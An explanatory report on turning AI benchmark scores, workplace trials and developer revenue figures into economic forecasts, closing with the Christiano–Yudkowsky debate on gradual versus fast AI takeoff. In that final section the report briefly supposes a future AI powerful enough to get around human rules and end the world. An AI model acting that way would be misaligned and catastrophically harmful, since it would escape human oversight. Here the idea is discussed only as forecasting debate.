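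Lu and colleagues give an example of what maintainers object to. The task was to create a single function through which a program would print all its warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and printed the remaining lines the old way. The user would see the right message, so an ordinary test would pass. But if somebody later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place.

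FrontierCode catches such faults, but its score can understate the share of changes that maintainers would merge. A rejected change gets zero, while a change that meets every requirement can still lose points for style. A score of 49.1% therefore means that at least 49.1% of the changes met the requirements for merging.

In all these tests, the work is still tidier than it is in an office. Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply the necessary information at the start and involve no discussion with a client. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to less than half their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee,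 though they included the top two models on its index of general capability. The models could still be useful to Epoch as assistants, because a draft that falls short of that standard can still save time.

### The length of task a model can finish

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR paid people to do software and research tasks and timed those who succeeded. It then gave the same tasks to twelve models. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, so METR fitted a curve to each model's results and found the task length at which the curve crossed 50%.

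The time horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to nearly two hours for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. It had doubled about every seven months, which is a little more than tripling each year. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and says the author had expected about 24 hours by the end of the year. *METR Time Horizons* estimated that the horizon had recently grown about tenfold a year.

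A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a customer can hand over 12-hour jobs and forget about them. The curve METR fits has the form

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β,

where p is the chance of success, t the length of the task, h the time horizon and β a number that sets how steeply success declines. In METR's 2025 results, the length at which models succeeded 80% of the time was about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which makes β about 0.86. With the same β, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 2.4 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about three and a half minutes. The last figure is rough, because it depends on the far end of the curve. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* also noted that the 50% and 80% horizons, which used to grow together, have begun to diverge, so it is safer to look up the 80% figure than to infer it.

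By the break-even rule, an AI that succeeds half the time is worth paying for only if checking its work is cheap. Suppose a 12-hour task costs $960 by hand and $20 by AI. If the task is to write a program that someone can test and review for $80, using the AI saves about 40%, because the average cost is $580, including redoing failed attempts by hand. If the task is a market analysis that someone can check only by repeating half of the research, for $480, the average cost rises to $980, which is more than doing it by hand.

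Automatic checking also makes it practical to try again. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of being correct, five attempts will produce at least one correct answer 97% of the time, and the computer can identify it. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that misunderstands a problem may do so every time, but repetition still helps. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale*, by the data company Snowflake, one agent solved 62 of 65 programming tasks at least once in three attempts. Repetition is much less attractive when a person has to judge every attempt. On GDPval's figures, retrying until the work was good enough would have cost $222 per task with GPT-5 but about $680 with GPT-4o, nearly twice the cost of the professional.

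For some work, a 50% success rate is worthless even if everyone can see the failures. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* gave the example of an AI that moves a large ship, because the voyage costs the same whether or not it succeeds. A 50% success rate is also worthless for making payments if the failures send money to the wrong account.

The newest time horizons are also the least certain. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added more tasks but still had few that the latest models could not do. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* notes that the times people need for the longest tasks are often estimates.

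There is also little reason to expect a time horizon measured on software to apply to other work. In the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as projects got longer. The Center for AI Safety found that models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. In GDPval, success did fall as tasks got longer, so the pattern may hold for documents and code but not for multimedia. The time horizon is therefore an unreliable way to forecast when AI will be useful to architects.

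### Trials with people at work

A randomized trial measures savings directly by randomly choosing who may use AI, or on which tasks, and comparing the results. The best-known example is METR's 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers listed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

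The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). The participants knew their projects very well, so they had less to gain from help than a newcomer would, and they had to correct code that broke the project's unwritten rules. The result is therefore weak evidence about beginners or later models. It is much stronger evidence against relying on people's own estimates, since the participants were wrong about the direction of the effect on work they had just finished.

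METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included a slowdown of up to 9%. METR considered the data unreliable and thought the true saving was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, which probably removed many of the tasks where AI helped most. Others ran several agents at once, which made it unclear how much time they had spent on each task.

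The refusals are themselves useful evidence for forecasting revenue, because people who turn down paid work to avoid losing a tool will probably pay for it. However, METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may explain some of the refusals.

In customer support, the gains appeared earlier. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could use or ignore. Agents with access resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced agents improved in speed and quality, whereas the best agents became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. The company did not assign access at random, so the evidence is a little weaker than a randomized trial's, but the researchers could compare agents who had the assistant with those still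 waiting for it.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon et al., 2025) reports a six-month trial with 7,137 workers at 66 firms, some of whom received an AI tool inside their email, meeting and writing software. In the second half of the trial, those who used the tool spent two fewer hours a week on email, but the researchers detected no change in the amount or mix of other work. At $40 an hour, two hours a week are worth about $350 a month, far more than such a subscription usually costs. But an employer who pays the same salaries for the same output has not saved that money, and may not renew the subscription.

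### Why scores, estimates and savings differ

A test score covers only the tasks that AI might take over, while a trial at work can also include the rest of the job. If a programmer spends 30% of the week writing code and AI halves that time, the week's work takes 15% less time. Even a perfect, instant AI could save no more than 30% unless it also took over meetings, planning or review. Brand and Burnham expect that when AI scores high, workers will spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking, as has already happened in programming.

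Users' estimates go wrong for other reasons. Writing a prompt and waiting may feel easier than writing code, so the time seems shorter. Users may also compare the time a task took with AI to the time it would have taken by hand, though without AI they might have done a simpler version or skipped it. The extra work may be worth something, but it doesn't reduce the wage bill.

Trials go out of date. METR's first trial used tools from the first half of 2025, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in the thirteen months after October 2025. Forecasters need both new test scores, which are better evidence of what the latest model can do, and older trials, which are better evidence of how much of a model's ability turns into savings. They should update the test scores more often.

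### From a test score to a paying customer

The following procedure turns a score into a rough judgement about whether people will pay.

1. Choose a specific buyer and task, and find the test that most resembles it. Use the score for that kind of task if there is one, and prefer scores from human graders.
2. Estimate how many of the successes the buyer would accept. For code that has only passed automatic tests, half is a reasonable first guess.
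3. Try the AI on the buyer's own past work. Snowflake built its 65 tasks from changes that its engineers had already merged. Agents passed 80% of attempts on changes written only in Java, a programming language, but 55% on changes that combined Java with C++. A public test would have hidden that difference.
4. Time the review and the repairs, estimate the loss from mistakes that slip through, and apply the break-even rule.
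5. Multiply the saving by the number of tasks, and ask what the buyer will do with the time. If the answer is unclear, give the tool to a random half of the staff for a few weeks and measure their output. Then see whether the buyer renews at full price.

If a coding model scores 70% on automatic tests and maintainers would accept half of its successes, its usable rate is 35%. For a task that costs $80 by hand, $2 by AI and $20 to review, the average saving is 0.35 × $80 − $22, or $6. A team that does 500 such tasks a month saves $3,000 and might pay several hundred dollars for the tool. If the trial in step 3 shows that review costs $30, the team would lose an average of $4 per task and have no reason to buy the tool, even though the model's test score is the same.

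## Checking the forecast against revenue

A buyer who renews at full price has decided that a capability is worth more than it costs, so revenue is a good check on forecasts made from tests and trials. Developers rarely break down their revenue by task, but the record since 2020 shows a rough order. Text generation earned a little, chatbots earned far more, and coding agents, which write, run and correct code with little supervision, brought the fastest growth.

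### What people have paid for

OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, an early large language model, in 2020, and companies such as Jasper used it to build tools that drafted marketing copy. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI took in $28 million in 2022, including the first month of ChatGPT. The makers of writing tools therefore paid OpenAI less than that in 2022, whatever they charged their own users. In the same year, GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software projects, began charging individuals $10 a month for Copilot, a code-completion tool that suggests the next few lines as a programmer types.

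ChatGPT and the stronger GPT-4 model then increased OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold. Its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) reached $1 billion in 2023. Its 2024 revenue was $3.7 billion, according to Silicon UK (2025), and most of it came from ChatGPT subscriptions.

Anthropic sold mainly to businesses. Its revenue run-rate tripled from $1 billion to $3 billion in the first five months of 2025, largely because of demand for code generation. Claude Code, its coding agent, came out as a preview that February. By October it had a run-rate of nearly $1 billion, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic στοχεύει σχεδόν να τριπλασιάσει τα ετήσια έσοδά της το 2026* (2025), and in the second quarter of 2026 PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) put it at $2.5 billion and growing. Those figures understate what Anthropic earns from coding because they leave out Cursor and other coding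 tools that run on its models.

Anthropic's 2025 revenue included about $3.8 billion from pay-per-use and $789 million from subscriptions, a split of roughly 83% to 17%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Anthropic expects pay-per-use to remain the large majority.

The table compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue. Anthropic's annual figures come from Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO*, and its quarterly figures come from Sacra (2026), which tracks private companies. OpenAI's figures for the latest two quarters come from Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), with the earlier quarter calculated from the growth rate.

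| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | $3.7 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | Nearly three times Anthropic's |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | – |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | About $6.7 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $10 billion |

Google's AI revenue is harder to isolate. Google Cloud took in $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 103% more than a year earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026), but that total includes ordinary computing services and sales of Google's own AI chips. Google reports its AI subscriptions together with YouTube subscriptions and devices, and that category brought in $14.3 billion, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026). Google also rents computing power to Anthropic, so adding the two companies' revenue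 would count some money twice, once when a customer pays Anthropic and again when Anthropic pays Google.

Developers' financial accounts are little help in checking the forecasts for customer support, clinical notes or security. A company that sells an AI note-taker to hospitals may buy tokens from a developer, which records the sale as usage, just as it would a sale for coding. Forecasters need revenue figures from the companies that sell the finished products.

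### Why coding led

By the break-even rule, fixing a bug, answering a customer's query and translating a few pages all need almost the same success rate. They differ much more in what a customer would pay once the AI exceeds that rate. With the costs assumed earlier and a success rate of 60%, AI saves money on a bug fix at any price below about $20, on the translation below about $7 and on the query below about $2. A successful bug fix is worth more because programmers' time is expensive.

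Charging by the token lets revenue grow with the amount of work the AI does. An agent that reads a large body of code, runs the tests and tries again uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question. Office workers who don't write code spend much less. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they average under $75 a month on Anthropic's business plan, which is less than two hours' pay at $40 an hour. This low spending is consistent with the trial in which an AI tool cut office workers' time on email but did not detectably change their other work.

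You and Bye suggest that revenue accelerated in 2026 because coding agents reached a critical threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. The break-even rule gives a reason to expect such jumps, because if many coding tasks have similar thresholds, a modest improvement can make many of them worth handing over at about the same time. The evidence for You and Bye's explanation is mostly the timing, and some of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking OpenAI. But the two companies' combined run-rate grew 3.5-fold in about eight months, from $30 billion to $105 billion, so Anthropic was not just taking a larger share of a fixed market.

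Anthropic's reliance on coding is also a risk. PitchBook credits Claude Code with 54% of the market for coding tools in large companies, and warns that Anthropic's revenue base would narrow if spending on coding levelled off or customers moved to specialised tools.

### Run-rate and booked revenue

A company books revenue as it delivers the service, whereas a run-rate is a projection, typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12 (Willison, 2026). The two numbers can be far apart in a fast-growing business. Anthropic finished 2025 with a run-rate of about $9 billion but booked only half that during the year.

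Annualizing a single quarter's growth widens the gap between forecast and revenue. Mentat's *The 8x forecast error* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying that the company planned for tenfold annual growth and saw an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026. A run-rate that triples in one quarter would grow 81-fold in a year if it tripled every quarter. Booked revenue rose from about $2.0 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which compounds to 29-fold over a year. Both calculations assume that three more quarters will match this unusually fast one.

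Booked revenue can also show that a reported run-rate is wrong. In September 2026, CNA's *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says* reported that OpenAI's run-rate had risen more than 70% since the start of July, to nearly $70 billion. According to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026), the correct figure was about $50 billion. Investors had applied Anthropic's method to OpenAI, got a base of $40 billion and added the 70%. A run-rate that grows 70% to reach $50 billion starts at about $29 billion and averages about $40 billion over the quarter, which gives $10 billion in revenue, the amount OpenAI booked. Growth from $41 billion to $70 billion would have produced nearly $14 billion.

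### Cloud partners, large customers and investors

Many businesses buy AI models through a cloud company they already use, such as Amazon, and the cloud company keeps a share of the price. Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and the cloud company's share as a marketing cost. OpenAI counts only what it receives from the cloud company. So if a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $16, Anthropic would report $100 in revenue and OpenAI $84.

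Reuters found that Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales, about $2.16 billion, through Amazon and Google, and paid them about $351 million in fees. Subtracting the fees would lower its revenue for the year by almost 8%. OpenAI has complained that Anthropic's accounting method inflates its revenue by billions of dollars. If fees were the same share of revenue in 2026, they would total about $2.5 billion over the first nine months, so the complaint is plausible. But subtracting them would still leave Anthropic with more than $15 billion in third-quarter revenue, well ahead of OpenAI.

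A small number of customers account for much of Anthropic's revenue. In 2025, two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of it, or about $550 million. Muppidi and Hirsch, two reporters who examined the company's share prospectus, report that five customers supplied roughly 25% in the first nine months of 2026, an average of about $1.7 billion each. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that customers who spend at least $100,000 a year supplied 74% of revenue in the first half. Many of the largest customers can reduce their spending at any time, and an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual."

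Existing customers also account for much of the growth. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic's total revenue over 12 months grew about 13-fold. If both figures cover comparable customers and periods, roughly two-thirds of the latest year's revenue came from customers Anthropic already had. A forecast of its revenue therefore depends more on whether those customers keep finding more work for the models than on how many new ones sign up.

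Some of Anthropic's investors also supply it. Amazon and Google own large stakes, provide its computing power, sell its models, buy them for their own use and compete with it. Anthropic's November 2026 share sale included a $26 billion private placement with six companies that make chips or run data centres (AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC), according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

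Demand for AI can look larger than it is when a developer's investors are also its suppliers or customers. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends the money on renting the cloud company's computers. The cloud company reports $10 billion in revenue, though nobody outside the two firms has bought anything. The developer's revenue hasn't changed. That revenue becomes doubtful evidence of demand only if the investor also buys the developer's models, because the investor gains when the developer's sales rise and might buy less if it had no stake. The best evidence of demand is therefore revenue from customers who don't own part of the developer or sell anything to it.

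### Use that leaves no revenue

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. OpenAI told investors that it has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of weekly users according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), so more than a billion people use it for free each week. They may value it highly, but their use appears in OpenAI's accounts mainly as a cost. KultureGeek's *Alphabet : des résultats record au troisième trimestre 2026* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini app has a billion users.

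Internal use produces no revenue either. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026) reports that Anthropic valued its own use of Claude at the prices customers pay. In April 2026 that value exceeded the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares. The estimate may be too high, because employees who don't pay for each request will make some that aren't worth the price. Even so, a forecaster who looked only at sales would miss one of the largest uses of Anthropic's models.

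### Projections and outcomes

In 2025, companies' revenue forecasts for the next few months were accurate, but Anthropic's forecasts for 2026 were much too low. The forecasts in the table come from Silicon UK, Liberal.gr and The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025).

| What the company forecast | When reported | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue in 2025 | Mid-2025 | More than $12 billion | Nearly three times Anthropic's $4.59 billion |
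| OpenAI's run-rate at the end of 2025 | Late 2025 | $20 billion | About $21 billion |
| Anthropic's run-rate at the end of 2025 | October 2025 | $9 billion | About $9 billion |
| Anthropic's run-rate in 2026 | October 2025 | $20 billion, or $26 billion at best | $65 billion by the end of July |
| Anthropic's revenue in 2026 | November 2025 | $15.2 billion | $33.2 billion in the first nine months |

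Anthropic's revenue passed its full-year 2026 projection of $15.2 billion before the end of June. If revenue stayed at September's level for the rest of the year, the total would be about $51 billion, more than three times the projection and well above the $38.9 billion it had projected for 2027. It had expected $70 billion in 2028. Its target for that year is now $190 billion to $200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026).

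Anthropic's revenue had grown nearly twelvefold in 2025, and its projection assumed that growth would slow to a little over threefold. The assumption was reasonable, because growth usually slows as companies get larger. But the projection appeared just before coding agents improved enough to bring in much more work, which no one could have predicted from past sales alone. A forecaster who also followed the coding tests would have had a better chance.

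Repeating 2025's growth rate would have given a forecast of about $54 billion for 2026, close to where the year seems likely to end. But the same method would predict more than $600 billion for 2027, at least three times Anthropic's target for 2028, so one good result is a poor reason to trust it. A wide range would be safer, with one case in which existing products spread more slowly and another in which a new kind of work becomes worth handing to AI.

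### The slower third quarter

Anthropic's revenue grew 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, after growing 144% the quarter before. At 47% a quarter, it would still grow nearly fivefold in a year, about as fast as Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue grew in 2025.

The monthly figures look worse. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, pointed out that a run-rate of $65 billion in July implies revenue of about $5.4 billion that month. Three months at that level would have produced $16.3 billion, and Anthropic booked only $0.7 billion more than that for the quarter. Growth in August and September therefore averaged about 4% a month, down from about 33% a month from January to July. The 4% estimate would be somewhat higher if $65 billion was the rate at the end of July, but growth would still have slowed.

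Understanding AI raises the possibility that most customers who would pay for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products already do. Falling prices could also slow revenue growth, even while use grows. *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好* (赵, 2026) cites figures from the payments company Ramp suggesting that businesses were using AI more but spending no more on it, because they were moving to cheaper open models. Anthropic's own price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its third-quarter growth, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Without them, revenue would have grown about 52% instead of 47%, so they explain only a small part of the slowdown.

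Surveys give the saturation argument some support. The Russian business magazine Инк (2026) describes a survey of nearly 400 companies in April and May, in which one in four had delayed or cancelled AI projects. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported similar disappointment in a Bain survey published by early June. But Anthropic's revenue more than doubled that quarter. Many companies can be disappointed while a few large customers spend enough to keep revenue rising.

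The setback may instead have been temporary and specific to Anthropic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi argues that customers disliked several of the models Anthropic offered over the summer, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He expected Anthropic's sales to recover with Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's revenue grew nearly 50% in the third quarter, helped by new models and price cuts. If the whole market had been saturated, OpenAI's growth should have slowed too.

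Blodget also considers whether August is a slow month for business customers, and whether Anthropic lacked the capacity to serve everyone who wanted to buy. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the company was short of capacity and that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. In the third quarter, Anthropic paid high prices for extra computing power on short contracts. That would be strange if demand were weak, though it may have signed some of the contracts before growth slowed.

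Some of the earlier growth may also have come from other developers who bought access to Claude for distillation. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) notes that Anthropic has been trying to limit this and has not disclosed how much revenue comes from it. Blocking these buyers would slow growth even if demand from ordinary customers stayed the same.

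The evidence favours a temporary setback, mainly because OpenAI kept growing. Sacra's estimate that Anthropic's run-rate reached $80 billion by the end of October also supports this, since the September figure was probably about $71 billion. But lower prices could still hold back a recovery. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A customer who switches has to give Opus 5.5 two-thirds more work before Anthropic earns as much as before.

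Fourth-quarter revenue will help settle the question. If monthly revenue stays at September's level, the quarter will bring in just under $18 billion. At a steady run-rate of $80 billion, it would bring in $20 billion. A total near $18 billion would support saturation, and one well above $20 billion would show that growth had resumed.

### What has earned little so far

Driverless taxis are the clearest case of a capability that many people, including Frey and Osborne, expected to arrive early but that has earned little. Alphabet, the parent company of Google and Waymo, reports Waymo's revenue together with that of its other experimental businesses. The group had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to KultureGeek. Anthropic earned that much revenue in about two days. The group's revenue rose only from $373 million to $382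 million in the year to the second quarter, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ yatırımları meyve verdi* (2026), though growth at Waymo could have offset a decline elsewhere in the group. The low revenue fits the very high break-even success rate for driving.

Advertising supports much of the consumer internet, but it has so far added little to AI revenue. OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By August they were on course to earn $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). That is about 2% of the company's September run-rate, though it is too early to tell how much the ads will eventually earn.

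General office work has the largest gap between expectations and revenue. Anthropic values the world's knowledge work at $40 trillion a year, and its July run-rate was less than 0.2% of that, even with coding included. Its office agent, Claude Cowork, appeared in January 2026 and attracted users faster than Claude Code had at the same stage. To earn comparable sums, Cowork will have to take on work that employers now pay someone to do, because even ten million office workers at under $75 a month each would bring in less than $9 billion a year.

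## What early revenue says about the path to advanced AI

AI revenue is also evidence about how advanced AI will arrive. Some researchers expect a gradual takeoff, in which weaker systems transform the economy first. Others expect a fast takeoff, in which AI has little economic effect until a system can do nearly everything. A gradual takeoff would let people learn from the failures of weaker systems, and governments would already be paying attention. In a fast takeoff, any safeguards would have to be ready before that system appeared.

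### The case for a gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay. He argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself. If many people are trying to make it, and the worse version is nearly as valuable, somebody will make the worse version first. He concludes that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will have built a slightly weaker one that has already changed the economy.

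Profit gives developers a reason to build weaker AI before stronger AI. Suppose a developer can raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, someone would almost certainly have found it worthwhile to raise $5 billion for an AI that could merely transform the economy, and earn enormous profits for those six months.

Christiano measures takeoff by world output, the combined GDP of all countries. He calls a takeoff slow if output finishes doubling over four years before the start of the first year in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. World output normally grows by 3% or 4% a year, so even his slow takeoff would mean growth about five times as fast as usual.

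Human evolution is a difficult case for this argument. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have had far less than a tenth of our effect on the planet. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build things, so this ability could jump as a side effect of something else. AI developers try to make their models useful, so he expects usefulness to rise more steadily.

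### Yudkowsky's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, answered the essay point by point. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) then debated it at length online. Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will come before a better one, but he denies that it will have nearly as large an effect. He gives the example of Bitcoin, which was not preceded a year earlier by a currency that used 95% of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

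He compares AI that improves AI to a nuclear reactor. If each neutron in a reactor produces 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction dies out, and if each produces 1.001, it grows. After 10,000 rounds, the first reactor has less than a ten-thousandth of its original neutrons, and the second has about 22,000 times its original number. An engineer who had seen only the first reactor would have observed nothing dramatic, even though the two designs are almost identical.

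Yudkowsky argues that evolution makes small changes, whatever it is selecting for, and that a fairly small change to an ape's brain produced a species that could build nuclear power stations. So there are designs in which a small change adds a lot of ability, and AI researchers might come across one before weaker designs have had time to spread through the economy.

Yudkowsky also doubts that weaker AI could move GDP much, because regulation holds back more of the economy than a lack of intelligence does. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day but need far longer to get permission to sell it. He expected world output to stay on its usual trend until an AI was powerful enough to get around such rules, and then the world would end. Christiano answered that there is plenty of room for growth in factories, solar panels, chips and data centres, and that some countries will allow people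 to build them.

The two also disagree about how thoroughly investors search for good ideas. Christiano thinks sudden jumps happen mainly in neglected fields, such as computer Go, where individual programmers had set the pace until Google's DeepMind put a large team on it. He expects that by the time advanced AI is near, developers will be competing with an industry that has invested trillions of dollars, leaving few easy gains. Yudkowsky replied that big advances often come from prototypes at the edge of a large field. He argued that even if companies spend a trillion dollars on AI, the system that matters could be a "weird prototype off to one side" that nobody else thought worth funding.

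Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding predictions that would separate their views before it was too late. Christiano guessed that Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, would soon earn under $10 million a year and then double its revenue annually. Doubling each year from $10 million in 2021 would give about $320 million in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, Claude Code alone was earning at about eight times that rate, so coding revenue was larger and rose more abruptly than he guessed. Yudkowsky had said that if he were to bet on a big jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated business like Codex.

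They did disagree about mathematics. In a later exchange, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave less than 4%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by at least 4 to 1, but it is weaker evidence about takeoff, because Christiano had thought a gold medal could come well before any massive economic effect.

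Christiano and Yudkowsky accepted one economic test of their disagreement, which was whether world output would grow 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Christiano thought this was very likely. Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to achieve, and said that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would look like the start of Christiano's scenario. However, the test could settle the argument in Yudkowsky's favour only after a catastrophe had happened.

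### Christiano's revenue calculation

Revenue offers an earlier test of whether takeoff will be gradual or fast, and in 2023 Christiano used it to estimate how much the evidence had already shifted. On the gradual view, general-purpose AI earns tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive, so revenue must first pass through every lower level. On the fast view, takeoff could begin at almost any level of revenue. Christiano assumed that, on this view, takeoff is equally likely to begin during each of the six tenfold increases from $10 million to $10 trillion. It is therefore as likely to begin between $10 million and $100 million as between $1 trillion and $10 trillion.

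If annual revenue reaches R dollars without a takeoff, the chance that the fast view gave to getting that far is

(13 − log₁₀ R) / 6,

because $10 trillion is 10¹³ dollars. The gradual view gave a chance of 1. Dividing 1 by the fast view's chance shows how strongly the evidence favours a gradual takeoff. At $1 billion, which Christiano expected the industry to earn in 2023, two of the six steps are used up. The fast view gave a two-thirds chance of getting that far, so the evidence favours the gradual view by 3 to 2. At $100 billion, only two steps remain and the ratio is 3 to 1.

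You and Bye cite estimates that the whole generative AI market had a run-rate of about $175 billion in June 2026 and was approaching $200 billion by late August. At $200 billion, which has a base-10 logarithm of about 11.3, the ratio is 6 / 1.7, or about 3.5 to 1. Christiano offered to raise the ceiling to $100 trillion to be more generous to the fast view. With that ceiling, the range has seven tenfold steps and the ratio falls to 7 / 2.7, or about 2.6 to 1.

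If everyone could see in advance that AI would earn at least $1 billion, reaching that figure was no evidence about the path to advanced AI, so the range should start at $1 billion.

| Revenue reached without a takeoff | $10 million to $10 trillion | $10 million to $100 trillion | $1 billion to $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.5 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 | No evidence |
| $100 billion | 3 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
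| $200 billion | 3.5 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| $1 trillion | 6 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely would now give the gradual view a 78% chance using the original range, or about 70% using the narrowest one. Someone who was initially 90% confident in a fast takeoff would still be about 72% confident using the original range. Even Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

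The ratio also rises slowly, from 3 to only 3.5 when revenue doubled from $100 billion to $200 billion. A forecaster who becomes much more confident after each record quarter is counting the same evidence several times.

Until a fast takeoff happens, this kind of evidence can only count against it. Christiano accepts that this looks unfair but thinks it is unavoidable. If one person expects a train at noon and another expects it at some random time during the morning, every minute without a train makes the second person's view less likely.

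### Does a fast takeoff predict anything about revenue?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects a fast takeoff, objected that Christiano had invented the prediction and then judged it wrong. Byrnes thinks that language models are a different kind of technology from the one that will lead to advanced AI, so his belief in a fast takeoff doesn't imply any limit on what language models will earn. To forecast their revenue, he would look at what the models can do and how large the relevant markets are.

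Byrnes also argued that the first few billion dollars of AI revenue should not have surprised anyone. People buy about $60 billion of translation a year, and tourists were already using poor machine translation in the 1990s. People who hold the gradual view predicted this early revenue, which was easy, but they also make the very controversial prediction that AI will earn tens of trillions of dollars. Being right about the early revenue is little reason to believe the larger prediction.

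Christiano replied that a claim about takeoff speed does limit what can happen beforehand. If language models transform the world before the other technology arrives, then takeoff was gradual, and the later technology matters much less. He concluded that Byrnes must believe earlier systems will fall short of transforming the world. Christiano asked where Byrnes expected them to stop, and why they could have an impact of $1 trillion but not $10 trillion. He also denied that the early successes were obvious, since nobody could be sure in advance that training a model to imitate human text would let it handle customer support or write useful code. His own estimate of the chance that scaling up such models would soon transform the world had risen from 25% to 50%.

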